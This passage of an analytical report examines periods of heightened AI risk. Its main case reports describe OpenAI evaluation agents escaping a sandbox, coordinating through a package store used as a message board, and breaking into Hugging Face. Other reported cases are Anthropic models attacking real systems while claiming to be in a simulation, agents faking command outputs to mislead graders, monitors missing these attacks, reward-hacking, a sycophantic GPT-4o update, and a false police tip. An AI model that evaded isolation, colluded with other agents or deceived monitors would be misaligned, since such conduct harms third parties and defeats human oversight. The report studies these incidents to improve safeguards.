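Neither leak is good evidence that the moment of transfer is dangerous. Encrypting the weights in transit and capping outgoing data at the developer would not have prevented either leak, because the developers intended the recipients to have working weights. LLaMA leaked soon after Meta distributed it, but Mistral's model was already old when it leaked. Both cases are better evidence for sending weights to fewer people. Mensch said that the leaked Mistral file carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify whose copy it was. This might deter an employee of another customer from leaking a model, but it could not undo the Mistral leak.

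The lack of known thefts is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a company whose weights were stolen would have strong reasons to keep quiet. Other kinds of security failures have become public. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and Anthropic's accidental exposure of the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in 2026. Neither company is known to have lost any weights in these incidents.

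Even if no theft had ever occurred during a transfer, the risk could still be serious. By a common statistical rule of thumb, an event that has not happened in *n* attempts has a probability of at most about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. If companies had made 300 large transfers without a theft, the chance of theft per transfer could still be as high as 1%. Nobody outside the companies knows how many transfers there have been, so the rate of theft during transfers can't yet be compared with the rate at other times.

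### Abandoned names

Engineers also bring weights into companies by downloading models from sharing platforms, and many products are built on these models. The danger here is sabotage by someone who swaps the model for another one.

In 2025 researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks described how an attacker can replace a model by taking over an abandoned name. Programs usually fetch a model from a platform such as Hugging Face by a name that combines the owner's account name and the model's title. If the owner deletes the account, a stranger may be able to register the same account name and publish a different model under the old title. Any software that still refers to the old name will fetch the stranger's model. The researchers tried this with abandoned names that still appeared in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues, and got their own code to run on the cloud machines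 that loaded the models.

This was a demonstration, not a criminal attack, but it does involve a window of vulnerability. The window opens when somebody else closes an account, perhaps after a merger or a change of name, and stays open until the user corrects the reference. Keeping a checked copy in-house would help, as would fetching one exact version of a model instead of whatever currently has its name. Extra vigilance during planned transfers would not help, because the timing of the window is unrelated to the user's own schedule.

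### Locking down a model family

Companies sometimes have to gather copies of a model's weights quickly. In July 2026, after models being tested broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set out to secure the internal research model mainly responsible and closely related models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the model family was shut down and its weights were locked. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. The report does not explain how this fits with the earlier shutdown, so either some work had continued or the earlier shutdown was narrower than it sounds. On 29 July, six days after the family was supposedly offline, staff found one more of its checkpoints still in use, though with little traffic, and shut it down.

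The search missed a checkpoint even though the conditions for finding every copy were about as good as they get. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff had used the model, teams from across the company were working on the response, and executives were getting regular reports. A company is probably less certain of where all its copies are when nobody is looking for them. A list of models may not be enough either. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report grouped its internal models under the names of the main ones, so an internal variant of Claude Opus 4.6 would apparently be listed as Claude Opus 4.6. Such a list is useful for judging risk, but someone who had to shut down every variant immediately would need a list of files and machines.

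OpenAI also moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began to replace the encryption keys. RAND recommends centralising weights in this way, but here it meant transferring them during a crisis, and moving a file usually means making a new copy before deleting the old one. Companies that already keep their weights in a few known places have less to move when something goes wrong. The report does not describe any theft of weights. If weights had been stolen, new keys would have protected only the copies OpenAI still held.

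### Copies that nobody can recall

Closing a fraudulent account, changing a stolen password or repairing a filter stops most of the harm, but a company has no such remedy once usable weights are on someone else's computer. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the network's design, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Thiergart adds that the developer loses any say over who uses the model and for what.

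A window of a few hours can therefore lead to years of damage. Suppose a stolen model does harm for two years, until freely available models are just as good, while an intruder who only uses a hosted model does harm for two weeks before the company shuts them out. If the harm per day is the same, the theft does about 52 times as much harm, and a company should be willing to spend as much to prevent one theft as to prevent 52 such intrusions. These figures are invented, and the ratio falls if public models catch up sooner. Still, because harm from a theft can last longer, transfers could deserve special protection even at a relative rate of 1.

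Encryption partly protects weights while they are being moved. A thief can't use an encrypted file without its key, so a sender can withhold the key until the file has arrived safely, and destroy the key if the file goes missing. The protection ends once the recipient decrypts the weights to run them, which is one reason RAND's experts strongly favored confidential computing, a way of keeping data protected inside the chip during use.

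Some developers deliberately publish their weights, making them available to everyone at once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. After release, the developer can't see who is using the model or trace misuse back to anyone. Others can remove the safeguards and share the altered model, and even further training for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken the safeguards. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make users switch to it.

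The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models, so it unsurprisingly also makes the case for openness. Outside researchers can examine an open model properly, hospitals and others with sensitive data can run it on their own premises, and defenders can adapt it without depending on a few suppliers. Tse and colleagues also point out that the largest models take a lot of computing power and skill to run or retrain, which limits the most serious misuse to well-resourced groups. For a model whose abilities are not especially dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the risks.

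Publishing the weights also removes any reason to guard them, because anyone can download them. But before publishing, the developer has to finish any test that might change its mind about the release. A company that hosts its model can launch it, watch how people use it and tighten the filters the following week. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower thresholds for the warning signs that trigger extra precautions for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

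## Case reports: evaluation runs with safeguards switched off

Developers have to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and the model itself can do damage during these tests. The tests only run with safeguards off, so the model doesn't have to find out when that is. During a launch or a transfer of weights, by contrast, the main worry is a person who takes advantage of the moment.

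### Why testers lower the defences

Tests of hacking ability are usually "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. ExploitGym, the test behind the most serious incident so far, has 898 tasks. OpenAI runs it without the filters that stop customers from using its models for attacks. With the filters on, the score would mostly show how well the filters worked.

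ExploitGym tests agents, which are models that work through a task by running commands on their own, so the model also needs a working computer and a way to install software. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox with no direct internet access and let it get software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network and that could fetch packages from outside. This was a reasonable compromise, but it meant that agents that should have had no internet access could reach a program that had it.

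Two other features of the test added to the risk, though neither involved a safeguard. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its commercial products allow, to find the upper limit of a model's ability, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox. Many of the tasks are also probably impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into the incident, gives the test designers' estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets have no solution of the intended kind. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among these. An agent trained to persist is likely to try illegitimate methods when it has days to work and no legitimate way to finish.

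### OpenAI's decisions from May to July

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's technical report, published a month later, dates events precisely enough to show what staff knew at the time of most of the important decisions.

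The first signs came during training. On 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in the package store, asking other agents to upload it. Others found notes there and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that should have been working alone. By 26 May some agents had also used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time, but the people who led the response in early July apparently did not know about the board or why it mattered.

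On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who investigated were largely right about what had happened, tracing the activity to ExploitGym and recognising that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop.

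This looks like the best chance OpenAI missed, and it came two weeks before the break-in. The mistake is understandable, because a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking. An engineer who stopped every run that set off an alarm would probably stop many harmless ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

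The agents kept going, and late on 4 July their heavy use of the store made it fail. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised administrator account and other evidence that the agents had taken over the store. The responders took the store offline that day, and over the next day or so they removed the password that agents had shared, blocked the route the agents had used and brought a fresh copy online. OpenAI let the evaluations resume on 7 July.

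The pause lasted about two days. It closed the hole that responders had found but did not change the agents' tendency to look for more. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but OpenAI had trained its research model while the board existed, and agents running that model soon built another. The earliest transcripts METR saw from the restarted tests begin at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. OpenAI's log shows agents back on the public internet at 00:06, about three hours later.

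On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its production systems and copy private data and source code. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

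The alert that finally led to action came on 19 July and concerned OpenAI's own network, not Hugging Face. Agents had turned back to that network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken those credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It later locked down the model's weights and paused some training, among other measures.

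An OpenAI team had seen the first signs about 46 days before the break-in, and on-call staff had investigated an alert 14 days before it. OpenAI recognised what had happened nine days after the break-in began, when Hugging Face had already dealt with it. The attack also ended without any decision by OpenAI. Most of the agents on the message board, including every major coordinator that METR identified, stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why. If they had kept running until Hugging Face shut them out a day later, the damage might well have been greater.

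### METR's count and its limits

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

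Few agents found the board, but of 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

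METR discloses several limits on its investigation. OpenAI restricted it to seven questions and to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May, the intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigators could not query the research model, and their records held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted.

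There was also far too much text for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR warns that these agents made errors and that it can't rule out deliberate deception. The counts are therefore estimates, though good ones, of the scale of the incident. The inquiry is strong evidence that agents meant to be isolated worked together. OpenAI is the only source on why staff let the run continue in June or restarted the tests in July.

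### Where OpenAI was watching

Before the incident, OpenAI had invested heavily in chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the reasoning a model writes while it works and flags signs of trouble. According to OpenAI, this covered many of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents. It did not cover the ExploitGym runs, so no system was reading the agents' reasoning as they planned to break out. OpenAI did have ordinary security tools there, which look for suspicious network activity.

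A filter that blocks attacks would have spoiled the measurement, but OpenAI could still have used a monitor that reads transcripts and alerts staff, which would not affect the score unless someone intervened. Testers who have to remove a filter have more reason than usual to add a monitor. OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on training and everyday coding, where its coverage was already good, and ran a test of hacking ability with neither a filter nor a monitor.

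OpenAI later estimated what several missing safeguards would have done.

| Safeguard | OpenAI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Filters against dangerous hacking requests | Would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe |
| The instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions use | Can make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer |
| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run | Would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested |
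| Chain-of-thought monitoring, as deployed since the incident | Would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in |

The monitoring estimate is the most useful one for timing. An alert more than a day before the first intrusion on 11 July would have come at least nine days before the alert that staff acted on. The agents would still have been looking for a way in, so stopping the tests then could have prevented the attack.

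But OpenAI made these estimates after the fact. While investigating, it improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved, so those monitors had an advantage that none would have had in July. Some of the other results come from what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. The staff on call on 27 June had an alert and a broadly correct explanation, but they let the run continue. OpenAI's new monitoring rules are meant to address this by specifying when responders should pause a run.

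Agents can also interfere with the records a monitor reads. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it studied, in which agents made the recorded result of a command differ from the real one. These were small trials, and the tampering was aimed at the grader, not human reviewers. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different logs or periods, but a company that relies on monitoring should know which records an agent could have altered.

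### Whether weekends mattered

The June alert (27 June), the July outage (4 July), the first intrusion into Hugging Face (11 July) and the final alert (19 July) all fell on weekends, and 4 July was also a public holiday in the United States. If the dates were random and independent, the chance of all four falling on weekends would be (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%.

That figure is misleading because these four dates could have been picked from many others in the incident. The timeline in OpenAI's summary marks ten dates, of which four fell on a weekend (4, 11, 12 and 19 July). By chance, about three of the ten would fall on a weekend, and four or more would do so 31% of the time. The agents also worked around the clock, and OpenAI gives times in UTC, so the first leak of data from Hugging Face's servers, at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, happened on Friday evening in San Francisco.

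Weekends could matter because fewer staff are on duty, so the dates when people had to respond are more informative. All three security alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came at weekends, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But the responses varied a lot. On Sunday 5 July, at the end of a holiday weekend, staff took the compromised store offline the same day. On Sunday 19 July, the alert came at about five in the morning in California, and staff were stopping runs before eleven. The weakest response was on Saturday 27 June, but OpenAI made arguably its most damaging decision, to restart the tests, on a Tuesday.

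OpenAI does not discuss whether weekends make a difference in either of its accounts, and METR's inquiry did not cover the company's response. One incident can't settle the question. OpenAI could learn more by comparing how quickly and cautiously staff handle alerts on weekdays and at weekends over a year, including alerts that turn out to be harmless.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests and found that three of its models had got into real systems at three organisations. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests with it, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access.

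In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic runs these tests before releasing a model, partly to find out what safeguards the model needs. But it did not learn that this model had attacked a real target until about seven months later, long after the information could have influenced the launch.

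The worst of the four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the Python package repository PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the test from an earlier point.

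As at OpenAI, the usual protections against hacking were off. Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and Anthropic's new live monitors catch such behaviour reliably. But a new system that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. This is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's estimate, since chain-of-thought monitoring works well on agents that write openly about breaking rules, as OpenAI's did, but less well on a model whose reasoning makes an attack sound harmless.

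Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened in environments properly cut off from the internet. That is probably right for tests where someone left a connection open by mistake, as happened at Anthropic. OpenAI's sandbox had no such connection, but its agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software they needed for the test. A company with more capable agents therefore also has to plan for isolation failing.

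Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers four kinds of action: exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting at data behind a fee or an access token, and evading limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier incidents.

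One case shows how long even a visible action can go unnoticed. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that the sender might have information about a case. The police learned of this only 81 days later, when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found that the website's records had the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. If the tip had looked more convincing, investigators could have spent much of that time on a false lead.

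Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent a repeat of the Philadelphia case during a test. However, a test on saved copies of web pages may not show how a model behaves on live ones, and the change doesn't cover ordinary internal use, where some of the October cases occurred.

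OpenAI's incident is a good example of evaluation as a window of heightened vulnerability. The company had removed filters, given powerful agents a great deal of time and left their reasoning unread, and the result was much worse than anything it has reported from everyday use. However, the agents had learned to communicate and to get around the network limits weeks earlier, during training. Anthropic's October cases fit that idea less well. The false tip came from a task that did not call for hacking, so a filter against hacking would have had little to block, and similar problems also arose outside evaluations.

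OpenAI also describes the July tests as routine, and a company that tests models constantly has no period without tests to compare them with. It may be more useful to define this window by conditions than by dates. A run is exposed when a capable agent has tools and a possible route to real systems, and nobody is checking what it does, whether or not the company calls the run an evaluation.

### What uneventful runs would add

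Incident reports rarely include the runs in which nothing went wrong, but some counts are available from 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran hacking tests on Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

| Tests | Runs with a problem | Runs examined | Share |
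|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests, first search | 6 | About 141,000 | 0.004% |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs from 7 July | About 700 | At least tens of thousands | Perhaps 1% to 4% |

The shares differ by a factor of thousands, partly because the tests differed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, whereas the models in Anthropic's own incidents got online because of a misconfiguration. AISI tested a single model on one challenge, while Anthropic's search covered many runs by different models. The AISI figure also includes any action beyond the scope of the test, a broader criterion than unauthorised access to somebody's systems. Without the totals of 43 and 141,000, a reader would see only nine bad runs in one case and six in the other, and might think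 the two were about equally dangerous.

Anthropic's records also allow a rough comparison between hacking tests and other work. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

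The first search found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. If the other 9 million or so transcripts contained none, the rule of thumb for events that have never been observed (a rate of at most 3 divided by the number of trials) puts their rate at no more than about one in 3 million. Serious incidents would then be roughly 60 times as common in the hacking tests, counted per run instead of per day. This figure rests on only three incidents, and many of the 9 million transcripts may mention a web address without the model having had real access to the internet, which would make the other work look safer than it is. Still, the gap is large enough that it probably isn't just an artifact of the counting.

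This comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from switching off safeguards. The hacking tests also instructed models to attack something, and the tests involved in the incidents had an unintended internet connection. To separate these causes, a company would have to run the same tasks in a sealed environment, changing one safeguard at a time. OpenAI found that its customer-facing setup can make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. That is a first step, but the setup changes several things at once.

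At one incident per 47,000 runs, a company that ran a million similar tests in a year could expect about 21 incidents. That calculation works for Anthropic's cases, where each model acted alone. It would have been a poor guide to the July attack, because OpenAI's agents could read one another's messages, and one agent's discovery could bring in hundreds of others within hours.

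## Case reports: release deadlines, leadership changes and crises

OpenAI staff let a dangerous test run continue in June 2026 and restarted the tests in July, without an attacker pushing them to do either. Decisions like these may go wrong more often when a launch date is close, a chief executive has just left or a government wants an answer within days. Such a period is a window of vulnerability only if the pressure changes what people decide and the changed decision makes harm more likely or more severe. Public accounts contain plenty of evidence that pressure changes decisions, but much less evidence that harm follows.

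### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The launch was the first big test of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example with biological weapons. The company's leaders had set a May date in advance, and some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry their tests to meet it, three anonymous sources told the Washington Post. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and testers fitted a set of evaluations into a single week despite complaints from staff, according to the article.

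OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests, also anonymous, told the Post that a week was enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had expected a tight schedule, so in the weeks before, it held dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, to let testing start as soon as the model was ready.

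In April the team had also agreed a fallback plan with the company's leaders. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was probably the most useful precaution, because after a bad result in the last week managers could have kept the date and lost only some quality, instead of having to choose between missing the date and launching a model they had doubts about. The plan helped the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, less. The team had to warn the group that it would have little time to study the results, and a reviewer in a hurry may not recognise an alarming one.

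The single week covered only the catastrophe tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its faults, had access to versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June, about ten weeks before the launch and six after it. OpenAI also held back some of the audio and visual features at first to continue its safety work. But the system card is dated 8 August, so outsiders waited nearly three months after the launch for the full account of the tests.

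Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, and there was no subsequent catastrophe of the kind the tests were meant to detect. Hurried and careful tests usually give the same result for a model well below the danger level. Testing for only a week would be much riskier for a model close to that level, because testers would need time to follow up ambiguous results.

In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, arguing among other things that it had cut GPT-4o's safety testing to a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Whether the shortened testing contributed to the death is hard to judge, because the tests were mainly about weapons, hacking and similar dangers. More weeks of them would not obviously have changed how the model spoke to a suicidal teenager, although a less hurried company might also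 have thought to test that.

### The flattering update

A later change to the same model shows the harm more clearly. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked good alone but together weakened the main reward signal used in reinforcement learning, which had been limiting flattery. One of these changes added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

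The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they had no test results to support this impression because OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Managers relied on the favorable results and launched the model, a decision OpenAI now calls "the wrong call".

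The update reached all users on a Friday. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Users therefore had the flattering model for about two days before the first fix and about four days before it was fully replaced.

ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare bad answer could have reached many people. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user testing the model pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." It is unknown how many people in real trouble received similar replies and acted on them.

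OpenAI does not mention a deadline for this update. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, and launches may have become routine enough for staff to approve one without careful review. OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look into the experts' doubts, because extending the same user trial would probably have produced more favorable ratings.

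Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted. OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy. The company has promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the metrics look good. This addresses the mistaken decision to release the model, and would help just as much at a company with no launch date.

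### From six months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers "just days" to check new models for safety, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). The report drew on eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, who said OpenAI had shortened testing because of competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. The model being tested was o3, which OpenAI launched later that month.

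The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports two further complaints. The first is that OpenAI had promised to test whether additional training, for example on material about biological weapons, could make a model more dangerous, but had done this only with older, weaker models. The second is that it tested checkpoints and then kept developing them before release. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

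Automation is a reasonable defence of shorter testing, since a computer can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, but it works less well for dangers nobody has prepared a question about. According to Windows Central, a person who knew about the GPT-4 tests said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testers with only a few days would have missed them unless they had worked much faster or known where to look. But GPT-4 was the first model of its strength, and its testers had to invent many methods that later teams could reuse, so some fall in testing time was to be expected.

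At least one outside tester, METR, had more time than the newspaper's headline figure suggests. It tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own. METR still considered the time "relatively short", and had tested the models only with simple software for using tools. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR expected to find higher performance with more effort. Short tests often miss abilities that a model has and rarely show ones it lacks, so a reassuring result from a short test deserves less trust than a worrying one.

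OpenAI judged o3 to be below the company's "High" risk level for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and self-improvement. None of the reports about the short tests links any harm to them.

### How long outside testers had in 2026

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists how long pre-deployment safety tests took, but only where companies or testers have made that public. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so a few entries may be wrong.

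| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |

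These times have not fallen steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview, several months before the Financial Times report, and three weeks with GPT-5 a few months after it. But neither of the 2026 entries is close to the 20 business days that a European Union code of practice describes as appropriate for most such tests. A voluntary US framework from 2026 would give the government up to 30 days with some models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that short tests mostly find obvious weaknesses, and that longer ones allow clearer conclusions but take more of a company's attention and may delay the release.

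Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of a safety check that did not happen because time was short. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a first version on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need a lot of time to develop the experiments it wanted, and declined to give a formal assessment. Hiring more people might not have helped much, because testers often have to see how a model behaves before they can design the next experiment.

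Because of the launch date, Anthropic went without Apollo's opinion. The date probably had less effect on whether Anthropic found the January incident, in which an early version of the model attacked a real target, because the company's first search of its records missed that incident even in July.

METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. METR had unusually good access, including to the model's unedited reasoning and to a version without the usual protections. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours with it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) with the affected attempts excluded. METR did not consider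 any of these a robust measurement. An extra month with the same tasks might have narrowed the range a little, but METR mostly needed harder tasks with fewer loopholes.

METR published its findings on 26 June. It could judge only the parts of OpenAI that it got to see, but it was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved and by OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use, because both made it likely that more serious problems would also be noticed. On the same day, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests took administrator control of the company's package store, in runs where no system was monitoring their reasoning.

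The number of days spent testing also doesn't measure how much work testers do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, tricks that get past a model's protections across many kinds of dangerous requests. That is about what 1,000 chips could do in a month. Before launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had government, private and internal testers spend thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. A company can do this work quickly if it is willing to pay, because many testers can try different attacks at the same time.

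In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is a good example of concentrating protection on a suspected window of vulnerability. The other teams presumably had less time for their usual work that month, and if any of that work involved security, some of the risk may have moved elsewhere in the company.

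### OpenAI's five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for failing to be "consistently candid in his communications" (quoted in techyes). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. By Monday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video company Twitch, and Microsoft had offered Altman a job. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

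Nobody else had set the directors a deadline. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their powers but on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, said under oath in October 2025 that the process had been rushed and the board inexperienced. He also described talks, within days of the dismissal, about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Such a merger would normally take months of study, but the directors were considering it while hundreds of OpenAI staff were preparing to resign.

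Accounts differ on whether safety concerns led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman. WilmerHale found that concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products did not lead to the decision. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true if the directors' main concern was that they couldn't trust what Altman told them, including about safety.

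The crisis could have made an attack on OpenAI easier. The company had three chief executives in less than a week, so an employee who got an urgent instruction from "the new CEO" would have had trouble checking whether it was genuine. Hundreds of people who expected to leave still had access to the company's systems, and some may have been tempted to take work with them. The crisis ended before the mass resignation could happen, but if they had all gone to Microsoft, a few dozen colleagues would have had to guard some of the most valuable model weights in the world. Ordinary work evidently continued, since OpenAI opened ChatGPT's voice feature to all free users on the Tuesday. The published summary of WilmerHale's review deals with how and why the board acted, so it doesn't show whether anybody neglected security during those days.

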